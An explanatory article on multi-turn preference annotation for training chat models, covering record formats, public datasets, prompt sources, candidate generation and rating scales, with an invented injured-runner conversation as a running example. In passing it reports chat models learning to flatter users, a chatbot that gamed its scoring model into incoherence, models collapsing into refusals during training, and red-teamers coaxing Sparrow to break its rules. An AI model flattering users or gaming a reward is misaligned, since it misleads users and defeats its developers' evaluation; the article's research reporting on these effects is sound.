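# Multi-turn preference annotation: collecting human choices between chatbot answers over a whole conversation

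## What multi-turn preference annotation records

Multi-turn preference annotation is a method of collecting human judgements about chatbot answers over a whole conversation. A person chats with a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it), sees two or more answers to each message, picks the one they prefer, and continues the conversation. Companies and researchers use the recorded choices to train chat models and to compare them. A turn is one user message and the assistant's answer to it. The method is called "multi-turn" because it covers several turns, unlike simpler setups in which someone judges a single answer to a single question.

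### Why chat models learn from human choices

Before any human feedback, a language model has only learned to continue text. Its developers want answers that help the user, get the facts right and do no harm, but nobody has managed to write these goals as a formula that a computer could optimise. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introduction to the field, Lambert describes preference data as a stand-in for the missing formula. This is practical because judging an answer is easier than writing one. Many people who couldn't draft a good training plan for a runner could still say which of two plans looks better.

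Some experimental evidence also supports learning from comparisons instead of from good examples alone. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compared models trained both ways on the same tasks. On tasks where answers range from worse to better, such as summarising, the models that learned from comparisons were much better at recognising good answers. On tasks where answers are simply right or wrong, such as writing code that must pass tests, the two methods performed about equally well. Most requests to a chatbot are probably more like the summarising tasks than the coding ones.

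People are too slow to judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices. The reward model scores a possible answer to a conversation. Developers train it until the answers people chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. It can then score answers that no person has seen. Developers use these scores to train the chat model to produce higher-scoring answers, or to filter its output. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) often had a model write sixteen answers and kept the one with the highest score.

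A reward model can only learn what the choices contain. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the others shown, and all of them may be wrong. Annotators also miss errors. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had instructions to reward honesty but still often preferred answers with broken web links.

### The basic loop

The annotator, the person who judges the answers, writes a message to the assistant or starts from one that the researchers supply. The interface then shows two or more candidate answers, and the annotator picks one. The annotator then writes the next message, usually continuing from the chosen answer, and the steps repeat.

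Each pass records one comparison, a judgement between candidate answers that share a history. The history is everything said before the candidates, including the user's latest message. Conversations in Bai and colleagues' data typically yielded about four comparisons, each between two candidates. Community Alignment, a large preference dataset from Meta described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has four candidates per comparison and two to four turns per conversation.

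The example throughout is an invented five-turn conversation. In turn 1, a user asks for a training plan for a 10 km run, and the assistant writes one. In turn 2, she says her doctor has forbidden her to run for six weeks. In turn 3, she asks for week two of the plan. In turn 4, she argues that a short jog must be fine. In turn 5, she asks how many painkillers would let her run.

The message in turn 3 looks harmless by itself, and an annotator who saw only that message would probably choose the candidate with the fullest week of running. Turn 2 gives the annotator good reason to choose differently, so the record has to include the conversation history.

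### What one record contains

A dataset might store the comparison at turn 3 as follows. The entries are as invented as the conversation.

| Part of the record | Entry for turn 3 |
|---|---|
| History | The request for a 10 km plan and the plan itself; the news of the doctor's ban and the assistant's reply; the request for week two |
| Candidates | A: an ordinary second week with three runs. B: a reminder of the ban, and a week of gentle exercise without running to check with the doctor |
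| Choice | B |
| Strength of preference | "Clearly better", on a scale that also offers "slightly better" |
| Annotator | A code number that stays the same across all of this person's records |

The entries in these rows vary a good deal between datasets. Bai and colleagues asked annotators how strong each preference was, but used the answers only to discard the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. In PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, annotators score each candidate from 1 to 100. In Community Alignment, they only mark their favourite. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), which uses both datasets, explains that scores let a researcher order every pair of candidates and estimate by how much one beat another, whereas a single favourite leaves the order of the other candidates unknown. With four candidates, scores give up to six usable pairs, while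 a favourite gives only three.

Without the annotator row, a researcher cannot tell whether a hundred similar choices came from a hundred people or from one. Community Alignment and PRISM link choices to individuals, but according to a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's public data does not. Visitors to compar:IA, a French government website where members of the public compare chatbots, do not need an account. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) explain in *compar:IA* that this makes it easier to take part but provides less information about the participants.

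The table has no row for the annotator's reasons. An annotator may have picked candidate B because it respected the doctor's ban, or because it was shorter and friendlier, and the recorded choice would be the same. Some projects ask annotators for their reasons, and in Community Alignment, annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

### Judging a turn and judging a conversation

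A turn-level judgement evaluates one answer, or several candidates for that answer, given the conversation so far. A conversation-level judgement evaluates a whole conversation or is a choice between two. Users of compar:IA can make both kinds. They can react to individual messages and vote on the conversation overall, and the project publishes the reactions and votes as separate datasets.

It also matters whether the annotator is a participant, who judges answers in their own conversation, or an outside reader, who judges a conversation that other people or a model produced. An outside reader has to work out from the text what the participant meant and wanted. It is hard to say how much gets lost in chats, but research on social media posts gives some reason for caution. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people reported for their own posts with the labels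 others gave them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results may not carry over to conversations with an assistant, where a request for a training plan, for example, is easier to read than an emotion.

Participants have a stake in the answer, which can bias their choices. A user who badly wants to run may prefer the answer that says she can. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the person who writes the prompt should also judge the answers, since this may teach a model to tell people what they want to hear. Separating the two roles is awkward in a live conversation because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

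Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tested several of these arrangements in six-turn conversations with chatbots from Facebook's BlenderBot family. In one test, they compared a chatbot trained on dialogue with a version that wasn't, whose replies often made little sense in context. Participants who chose between the two chatbots' answers at every turn preferred the trained one on most turns in 93% of conversations. Outside readers who compared whole conversations preferred it 70% of the time. But when the chatbots differed mainly in the length of their answers, the outside readers showed a slightly stronger preference than the participants, at 77% against 74%.

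Smith and colleagues concluded that no method was best for every pair of chatbots. It is also hard to say why the methods differed, because the people choosing turn by turn took part in the conversations, while those comparing whole conversations only read them. The chatbots were crude by current standards, so the percentages should not be applied to current models.

### Why a conversation is harder to judge than an answer

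Ten annotators who start with the same opening message will probably write ten different second messages. By turn 3 they are judging answers in different conversations, so they may disagree because their tastes differ or just because their conversations do. Community Alignment contains 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which is unusual and useful. But its annotators wrote every message after the first themselves, so the overlap is in effect limited to the opening turn.

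Earlier choices also affect later ones. The continuation rule determines which candidate becomes part of the history, usually the one the annotator chose. If the annotator picks a cheerful answer in turn 2 that ignores the doctor's ban, every candidate in turn 3 follows a conversation in which the assistant has already ignored it. In PRISM, the first choice has an even larger effect because the model whose answer was chosen in the first turn writes all the later candidates. Four comparisons from one conversation are therefore not independent evidence.

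Some faults, such as repeating or contradicting an earlier answer, only exist across turns, so a judge who sees each answer alone will miss them. The early turns may also contain little to judge. Smith and colleagues found that their strongest chatbot won only about half the time in the first turn or two and did better later. It lost the opening turn badly to a much smaller chatbot, apparently because it was less likely to begin with "Hi" or "Hello".

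Asking for one verdict at the end does not fully solve this problem. In the same experiments, participants' final scores were more closely related to their ratings of late turns than to their ratings of early turns, which suggests that people give extra weight to what they have just read. In the runner's conversation, a good refusal in turn 5 could outweigh a careless answer in turn 3.

### From ratings to chat interfaces

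Researchers were collecting human scores of chatbot answers before the current generation of chatbots. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017), in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, paid crowdworkers to score how appropriate 4,104 replies to Twitter conversations were, and trained a model to predict the scores. The model resembled today's reward models, but it was built to evaluate chatbots and needed a human-written reply to compare each answer with. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the human scores, where 1 is perfect. The standard automatic measures of the time, which counted overlapping words, had much lower correlations.

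In *Towards a Metric for Automated Conversational Dialogue System Evaluation and Improvement*, Deriu and Cieliebak (2019) dropped the human-written reply, let chatbots talk to themselves, and had three judges rate each message from 1 to 5. A model trained on these ratings was good at picking the best of several answers. But when they used it to train a chatbot, the chatbot's score went up while its conversations became incoherent. They suspected that the scoring model had not learned to mark down very bad answers, such as empty or endlessly repeated ones, because the judges had never seen any as bad as those the chatbot now produced.

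Ratings were also less reliable than comparisons, because people are better at telling two things apart than at placing one thing on a scale. Smith and colleagues noticed that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues described a chat interface that showed users two answers and had them pick the more helpful and honest one. It was used both to gather feedback and to compare models. In 2022, Bai and colleagues used the same kind of interface to collect training data on a large scale. Google's LaMDA project, from the same period, still collected ratings of individual answers, so the field had not yet settled on choices.

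### Which human preference data is public in 2026

Several large collections are open to researchers. The figures below for the first three datasets come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for compar:IA come from Termignon and colleagues.

| Dataset | Who judges | What they record | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | 115 crowdworkers | A choice between two candidates | 169,352 comparisons |
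| PRISM | 1,500 people | A score for each candidate | 27,172 comparisons |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | A favourite among four candidates, often with a reason | 233,319 comparisons |
| compar:IA | Unpaid visitors, mostly French-speaking | Reactions to messages and votes on conversations | Over 250,000 votes by February 2026 |

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors vote between anonymous models, has also released conversations with votes, including a set from 2025. The chip company NVIDIA publishes human preference data under the name HelpSteer. The older sets are still in use. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of chatbots' tendency to agree with their users, draws on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and the Anthropic data.

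The compar:IA licence is open, but answers from proprietary models, and from some open ones, can be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released both the full human preference data behind it and the methods used to collect that data. Outsiders mostly do not know what the leading companies collect.

Some preference datasets contain a language model's judgments instead of human preferences. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of a popular training mixture of roughly 800,000 samples. The largest part, 340,025 samples, comes from UltraFeedback, in which the language model GPT-4 judged the answers. GPT-4 also judged the two smaller sets that the paper describes as multi-turn.

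The human datasets also differ from one another. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to predict which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and it correctly identified 86% of the conversations from Anthropic's data. Paid crowdworkers following task instructions evidently write to a chatbot differently from people who choose to use one themselves, so a result from one collection needs checking on another.

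## Choosing the opening prompts: fixed, written by annotators, or generated

Researchers can fix the opening message in advance, ask annotators to write their own, take messages from logs of real chats, or have a language model write them. Giving everyone the same prompts lets researchers study how much people disagree. When annotators write about their own concerns instead, the data comes closer to how people use chatbots. Large projects often combine sources, for example by fixing the opening message and letting annotators write the later ones.

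### Fixed prompts

The main advantage of a fixed prompt is that many people can judge the same candidate answers. If forty people read the same four training plans and ten of them prefer the gentlest, their disagreement must come from differences among them.

Zhang and colleagues used fixed prompts in a survey that helped them design Community Alignment. They prepared 60 everyday prompts with four answers each, and showed 20 of the prompts to each of 15,000 people in five countries, so about 5,000 people judged each prompt. One of the four answers was the default output of a Llama model, and the other three expressed different values. Participants in the United States picked the default answer 61% of the time, and those in India 35%. If the prompts had differed by country, the gap could have come from the questions rather than the people. Translation may still explain part of it, because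 most participants read the material in their own language.

For Community Alignment, the researchers had a Llama model write the fixed prompts. They gave it a use case, such as travel recommendations or planning, and asked for specific requests from a user's point of view. When the results were too vague, they had the model add detail. In their example, a request for help with a company culture statement specifies that the company is "a luxury hair salon chain". This produced 1,146 English prompts, which professional translators put into French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi.

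Fixed prompts only cover what the researchers thought of and were willing to ask about. The instructions to the Llama model ruled out physical and mental health, politics and misinformation, among other subjects. The runner's request for a 10 km plan might have been allowed, but an annotator would have had to add the doctor's ban. The researchers also favoured the use cases that people in the survey had disagreed about most. That is sensible in a dataset about differing preferences, but it probably makes the fixed prompts produce more disagreement than ordinary chatbot use would.

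Another weakness is that annotators may not care about the question. Someone who has never run can still choose between two training plans, but will probably judge them by tone or length because they don't intend to follow either one.

### Prompts that annotators write

After the fixed prompts, Community Alignment's annotators started conversations of their own. Zhang and colleagues wanted these to cover more of what people really ask. Because everyone did the tasks in this order, practice or tiredness could also explain a difference between the two sets of choices.

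The annotators' instructions asked them to talk about something that was important to them or represented their values. This wording came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which participants wrote every opening prompt. The study asked each participant for six conversations, two of each of three types, and participants chose the type before writing their first message.

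To find out whether conversation type affected the topic of the opening prompts, Kirk and colleagues used software to group the prompts by meaning. It sorted 70% of them into 22 topics and left the rest ungrouped. For each topic, they estimated how the conversation type changed a prompt's probability of belonging to it, controlling for the participant's gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion. Climate change was the only topic without a significant link to conversation type. The table shows some of the others.

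| Conversation type | What participants could write about | Topics linked to this type |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | Anything | Popular culture; recipes and cooking; travel recommendations |
| Values guided | Something important to them or that represents their values | Managing relationships; job search; religion and spirituality |
| Controversy guided | Something people in their community, culture or country would disagree about | Gender and LGBTQ+ identity; the Israel–Palestine conflict; abortion |

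A one-sentence instruction can evidently change what a dataset is about. The participants' backgrounds also had some effect. Of the estimated effects of identity on topic, 11% were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and participants from the United States asked about abortion more than those from any other region. The date probably mattered too, since Kirk and colleagues collected the conversations between 22 November and 22 December 2023, when the war in Gaza was in the news every day.

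The topics affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in controversy-guided conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models also did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, where people ask more about coding and other practical tasks. Kirk and colleagues list differences in the topics, the participants and the participants' incentives as possible reasons.

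This makes self-written prompts hard to use for comparing groups of people. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which men ask more about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly. Men would then give GPT-4 lower scores even if they had exactly the same taste in answers as women. The researchers acknowledge that letting people choose the subject complicates controlled experiments and limits statistical power.

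Some prompts overlap by accident. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists in nearly the same words. Their preferences still differed, which suggests that disagreement in PRISM doesn't come only from people asking different things. But PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, so these fourteen people did not all judge the same answers.

### Why overlap disappears after the first turn

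Even with a fixed opening prompt, annotators share the same conversation for only one turn. Suppose each turn offers four candidate answers and the conversation continues from the one the annotator picks. There are then 4 possible paths after one turn, 16 after two and 64 after three. The table shows how quickly the number of annotators needed grows if researchers want ten people to judge every comparison. It assumes that choices are spread evenly across the candidates and, for now, that everyone sends the same follow-up messages.

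| Turn | Possible histories | Candidates to generate | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 40 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 160 |

With only ten annotators, there is on average less than one person per history by turn 3. Real choices are not spread evenly, so more people would share a popular history. But those people would all have made the same choices in turns 1 and 2, so their agreement in turn 3 would probably overstate agreement among annotators in general.

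When annotators write their own follow-up messages, as in Community Alignment, their conversations diverge much faster. Even if two annotators pick the same plan, one may then ask for week two and the other about shoes, so the model has to write new candidate answers for each of them.

Researchers could also fix the later messages, but each scripted message has to make sense whatever answer comes before it. "Give me week two" works after almost any training plan, but "Can I move the Thursday run?" only works if the plan has a run on Thursday. Scripted messages therefore tend to be general requests. *SimulatorArena* (2025) argues that the pre-written user messages in well-known multi-turn tests such as MT-Bench make conversations unnatural and shallow.

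### Messages from real conversations

Another way to preserve overlap is to fix the entire history and collect a judgement only at the end. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons that NVIDIA built this way, with user messages from WildChat and ShareGPT, two public collections of chatbot conversations. Annotators saw the conversation up to the user's last message and compared two answers to it. Three to five people judged each pair independently. In the runner's case, all of them would read the plan, the news of the ban and the request for week two before choosing between the same two answers.

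This gives several judgements of a late turn, which Community Alignment and PRISM do not aim to provide. However, each conversation yields only one comparison, and none of the judges took part in the conversation.

The histories are also partly artificial. Wang and colleagues wanted no text from ChatGPT in their dataset, even as context, so they kept the users' messages but replaced the assistant's earlier answers with new ones from other models. The users, however, were replying to the original answers. If a user wrote "move the Thursday run to Friday" and the new plan has no run on Thursday, the message no longer makes sense. An annotator might then reward a candidate for handling confusion that the researchers introduced. This problem is most likely to affect short follow-ups that refer to details of an answer, which are also among the messages that distinguish a conversation from a series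 of separate questions.

Prompts taken from chat logs can leave out some kinds of request and become dated. Wang and colleagues limited the context to 2,000 words. They also removed prompts and answers that might be unsafe, so the dataset lacks much of what researchers would need to study harmful requests. Its coding and non-English prompts come from ShareGPT, whose conversations end in April 2023. They suggest that people may have asked easier questions in languages other than English at that time because they expected less of the models. That could explain why annotators expressed weaker preferences in the non-English part. However, a different company managed those annotators and may have trained them to judge more cautiously.

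### Messages written by a model

Model-written user messages are cheap to produce, and researchers can direct them towards a chosen subject. An early example that kept people involved comes from *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), the paper on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow. The researchers gave a language model a sample dialogue between a user and an assistant and had it continue in either role. Human raters chose the best of several possible user messages, then the best of several possible assistant answers, and the conversation continued from each choice.

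Raters in this task never had to think of something to ask, and they could avoid user messages that made no sense. But they could only choose from messages the model proposed, so if none of them mentioned an injury, the conversation would never reach that topic. It is also unclear what makes a user's message the "best", since nobody has the need that the message expresses. A rater might pick the most natural message or the one that is easiest to answer.

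Glaese and colleagues generated some messages, but had participants write the ones used to find out how Sparrow could fail. They gave each participant one of Sparrow's rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice, and asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it.

Newer systems often drop the human selection and have a language model play the user throughout. *SimulatorArena* found that simulated users can be an effective and cheap substitute for people in evaluations of assistants. Other recent evidence is less favourable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators on a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The assistants succeeded more often with the simulated users, which the paper describes as an "easy mode". The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas people expressed dissatisfaction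 where it was due. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models playing users wrote more predictable, cooperative and well-structured messages than real people do. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users were far more alike than the people they imitated and talked about different subjects.

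A language model that scores user messages may give simulated users credit for some of the same habits that set them apart from people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model scored the quality of user messages at 0.851 on average for simulated users and 0.772 for a reference set of existing dialogues. The paper notes that the simulated users were more cooperative and wordy, which the judge scored as fluent and on-task. The simulated conversations were also longer, and the scoring instructions rewarded sustained follow-up. On clarity and awareness of context, which depend least on length, the scores differed by only 0.01 to 0.03.

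Most of these studies evaluated assistants and did not collect preference data, so they don't measure how much worse a preference dataset would be with simulated users. Their excessive cooperation is still a concern. The runner's conversation is useful because she asks for week two as if the ban did not exist, and then argues. A cooperative simulated runner would probably thank the assistant in turn 2 and ask for stretching exercises, so the dataset would lack the turns that are hardest to answer well.

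### Should the person who wrote the prompt judge the answer?

Annotators who write their own messages usually also judge the answers to them. When the opening prompt is fixed or taken from logs, someone other than its author judges at least the first answers. Researchers disagree about whether it is better for the author to judge.

One reason to have the author of a prompt choose between the answers is that only she knows what she meant. If the runner asks for "week two", she knows whether she has forgotten the ban, wants to ignore it or expects the assistant to adapt the plan. An outsider has to guess, and may reward an answer to a question the runner wasn't asking. The author's choice also lets a live conversation continue. HelpSteer3 can rely on outsiders because its conversations are already over.

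However, people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. HelpSteer3 has people with relevant degrees judge its science questions and people with software engineering experience judge its code, and it encourages annotators to check claims online. People who write their own prompts may also reward answers that flatter them, which is the worry behind the question from John Schulman that Lambert relays. In Sparrow's rule-breaking task, the participant who tried to make the chatbot break a rule also decided whether it had, and may be too ready to see a violation after working hard to get one.

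*From Preference Data to Personalization* gives indirect evidence on flattery. The study used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user, then compared the scores with people's choices. Many pairs showed no difference in agreement. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These percentages are calculated from the paper's figures.

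Agreeing with the user is often appropriate, but it is more worrying when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer was 23.4 percentage points higher than the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, and 3.4 points higher in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, it was 2.3 points lower. The paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, so the two small differences may be little more than noise, but the one in Chatbot Arena is hard to dismiss.

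Who wrote the prompts cannot alone explain this pattern, because people in all three datasets judged answers to their own messages, except for Community Alignment's fixed openings. The paper suggests that the task matters. A visitor to Chatbot Arena may just pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment's instructions draw attention to values. Whether the request is real may also matter. A paid annotator who makes up a question from an injured runner gains nothing from being told she can jog, so she has less reason to reward flattery. But the main argument for letting her judge is also weaker, because she has no real intention that an outsider could misunderstand.

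A direct test would have authors and outsiders judge the same candidate answers in the same conversations. None of these three datasets contains both sets of judgements. Researchers could collect them without interrupting the conversation by letting the author choose as usual and having several outsiders judge a sample of the same comparisons later. If the outsiders rejected agreeable answers that the authors had chosen, mainly where the user was wrong, that would be much stronger evidence of flattery than any comparison between separate datasets.

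## Producing the candidates and recording the choice

Once a conversation has an opening message, researchers need candidate answers and a way to record which one the annotator prefers. The candidates limit what the data can show. If they all schedule a full week of running for the injured runner, her choice can't show that she wanted something gentler. The work repeats at every turn, so a question that takes the annotator one minute to answer adds five minutes to a five-turn conversation.

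The table compares five projects. Three are Meta's: Community Alignment and the chat models Llama 2 and Llama 3, which Meta described in *Llama 2* (2023) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The Llama models are old, but the reports on them are still useful because developers publish little about this work.

| Project | Candidates | Where they come from | What the annotator records |
|---|---|---|---|
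| Llama 2 | Two | Two variants of the same model | A choice, and its strength in four grades |
| PRISM | Up to four in turn 1, then two | Different models in turn 1, then only the winner | A slider position for each candidate |
| Llama 3 | Two | Two different models | A choice, its strength in four grades, and sometimes an edited answer |
| HelpSteer3 (last turn only) | Two | Two of 17 models | One of six grades or "neither response is valid", with a short reason |
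| Community Alignment | Four | One model | A favourite, often with a reason |

### Number, length and order

Meta's researchers used pairs of answers for Llama 2 mainly because they wanted the widest possible range of prompts. An annotator who reads fewer answers per turn has time for more conversations. Four candidates give three comparisons per turn instead of one, since the favourite beats each of the others. But those three comparisons share a winner, so researchers probably learn less from them than from three choices in separate conversations.

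Answers in the Llama 3 data averaged 284 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 words. Over four turns, an annotator would read about 1,600 words of answers with two candidates per turn, or 3,200 with four candidates. Tired annotators may skim. Among the known biases Lambert lists is that the beginning of an answer can influence the choice too much.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to answer in no more than 50 words, partly to reduce fatigue and partly to stop length from affecting people's preferences. However, a training plan for a 10 km run doesn't fit in 50 words, so an annotator would judge an outline instead of the kind of answer chatbots normally give.

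The order of the candidates may also matter if annotators favour the one they see first. In HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues found almost no overall preference for either position, with an average of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

An uneven split between first and second answers doesn't prove position bias, though. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a graduate computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. The students preferred the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%. But when they rated each answer separately, the first answers also scored slightly higher, so those answers were probably better. Showing the candidates in random order avoids this ambiguity, and is especially worthwhile in a conversation because a biased choice in turn 1 also affects what the annotator sees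 in turn 2.

### One model or several

Lambert recommends collecting comparisons between answers from the model in training, or from a closely related one. Models answer in different ways, and a reward model trained to score one model's answers may score another's inaccurately. According to the Llama 2 report, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the chat model changes. Meta's researchers therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and generated the candidates with the latest versions of the chat model.

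Two answers from one model can be nearly identical, so the Llama 2 team used two variants of the model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers compared models trained on different data or by different methods. They also built one model that specialised in code and another in languages other than English, and used them to collect annotations in those areas.

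In PRISM, the candidates vary less after the first turn because the model that won that turn writes both answers in each later one. Kirk and colleagues found that these later answers were more alike in style and content, and that participants scored them closer together. A small score gap in turn 3 may therefore mean that the two answers were similar, rather than that the participant cared less about the answer.

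### What four ordinary answers leave out

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether using many models would give annotators a wider choice, and found that the answers from 21 models tended to reflect much the same values.

Their survey of 15,000 people in five countries first measured what people wanted. Most of its prompts came with answers that differed along one of two dimensions, which the social scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from an international survey of values:

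- **Traditional or secular-rational:** traditional answers emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational answers emphasise reason and individual choice.
- **Survival or self-expression:** survival answers emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression answers emphasise autonomy, diversity and participation.

Participants saw the default answer from a Llama model, one answer from each end of a dimension, and a balanced answer. In every country, people's average scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share leaned towards each of the four combinations of values.

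These scores leave out every choice of the default answer, which people picked about half the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or towards self-expression, so participants often had two options on that side and one on the other. The correction is reasonable, but it also removes evidence that the default suited many people. When the researchers put the default choices back, the scores shifted towards self-expression. Many people still preferred survival answers, and opinion remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational ones.

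The researchers then gave the same prompts to the 21 models and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants' scores. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

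Annotators can choose an alternative only if the set of four candidates includes one. Averaged across the models, 85% of sets contained no traditional answer and 70% contained no survival answer. The paper's main text puts the share of sets without such an answer at 60–80%, which doesn't quite match these averages. Changing the temperature did not reliably help, since differently worded answers can express the same values.

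To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues had one model write all four together. Their prompt asked it to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and explained how to separate them. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the prompt named no specific values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%. This was a large improvement, but almost half the sets still had no survival answer.

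In one example, a user writes, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four ordinary answers from GPT-4o all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for answers reflecting different values, one welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for five minutes. An annotator's choice among these answers partly reveals what they want from an assistant.

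### Whether varied candidates improve training

To test whether the extra variety helps models learn, Zhang and colleagues prepared three sets of candidate answers to each opening prompt from PRISM: four ordinary answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately different answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o chose the answer in each set that best expressed a particular value, such as traditional values. The researchers used these choices to train or steer two Llama models, and measured how often GPT-4o judged that the adapted model expressed the value better than the original.

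The table gives these win rates for the smaller Llama model after training with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A rate of 50% means training made no difference.

| Value to learn | Ordinary answers, one model | Original PRISM answers, 21 models | Deliberately different answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
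| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across all four methods and both models, the deliberately different answers gave a higher win rate than the PRISM answers in 31 of 32 tests. The exception was steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples. Some gains were small. For example, the larger model reached only 55% for secular-rational values with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

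GPT-4o, rather than a person, made all the choices in these experiments, and it also evaluated the results. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, it scored 86% on the first dimension and 78% on the second. They point out that using the same judge throughout is still a fair test of the candidates, because if a model can't learn the judge's preferences from ordinary answers, those answers gave it too little to learn from. This is a convincing argument against ordinary answers, but it is weaker evidence that the new method would work as well with people, whose choices are less uniform and depend on much more than two dimensions of value. Zhang and colleagues also describe their positive result as the weaker of the two.

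PRISM's original answers are also harder to compare because they came from models available in 2023 and were limited to about 50 words. The two sets from the same Llama model provide a cleaner test, but even there the researchers had to restrict some models more tightly during reinforcement learning to stop them from collapsing into refusals. They often did this for the ordinary answers, which may have limited those models' performance. The results in the table don't have this problem.

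The experiments also used only the first turn of each conversation, so they don't show whether varied candidates help a model learn how to behave in later turns. By turn 3 of the runner's conversation, the most useful difference between candidates is probably whether they respect the doctor's ban. Four answers with different values could all respect it or all ignore it. To study this, a researcher could prompt for candidates that differ in how they use the conversation history, but these experiments didn't test that.

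### How Community Alignment put this into practice

In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, annotators saw three deliberately different answers and one default answer. In later turns, all four were deliberately different. The model also had instructions not to begin answers with phrases that announce a perspective, and to make each answer understandable without the others.

This change makes it hard to compare choices across turns. The default answer had been popular in the survey, but from turn 2 onwards annotators could no longer choose it. If their preferences seem to change after turn 1, it may be because the options changed. The later answers may also be less like those the model would normally give, which conflicts with Lambert's advice to collect judgements on a model's own typical output. Keeping a default answer in every turn would have reduced both problems,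 but left room for one fewer varied candidate.

Annotators were instructed to rely on their own opinions, not on what they thought the company would value, and to keep the messages in a conversation related to each other. The instructions were in English in every country. Before the main task, each annotator completed ten multi-turn practice tasks, some of which contained attention tests. In one of these tests, the user asked for a school essay, and only one candidate was an essay, while the others were a recipe, a joke and an answer about booking a cruise.

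The researchers removed anyone who failed two tests during training. A group of 500 annotators could start the main task only after passing at least 85% of its tests and writing adequate explanations for at least 85% of the choices that reviewers checked. In total, the project removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks.

These tests catch annotators who don't read the answers but may miss those who ignore the conversation history, since someone who read only the latest message would easily spot the recipe. A better test for later turns might include one candidate that follows the doctor's ban and three that plainly violate it.

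### Forced choices, grades and ties

A forced choice requires the annotator to pick a winner even when the candidates seem equally good. This is quick and always leaves an answer to continue the conversation from, but some choices are close to guesses.

Meta's researchers asked Llama 2 annotators how much better the chosen answer was, to identify which choices were guesses. A reward model trained to judge helpfulness then predicted people's choices on new comparisons correctly 81% of the time when the annotator had called the answer "significantly better", 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for "negligibly better" or unsure. Guessing would have been right half the time, so the model could barely predict the weakest choices. For Llama 3, the researchers trained only on choices with the two strongest grades.

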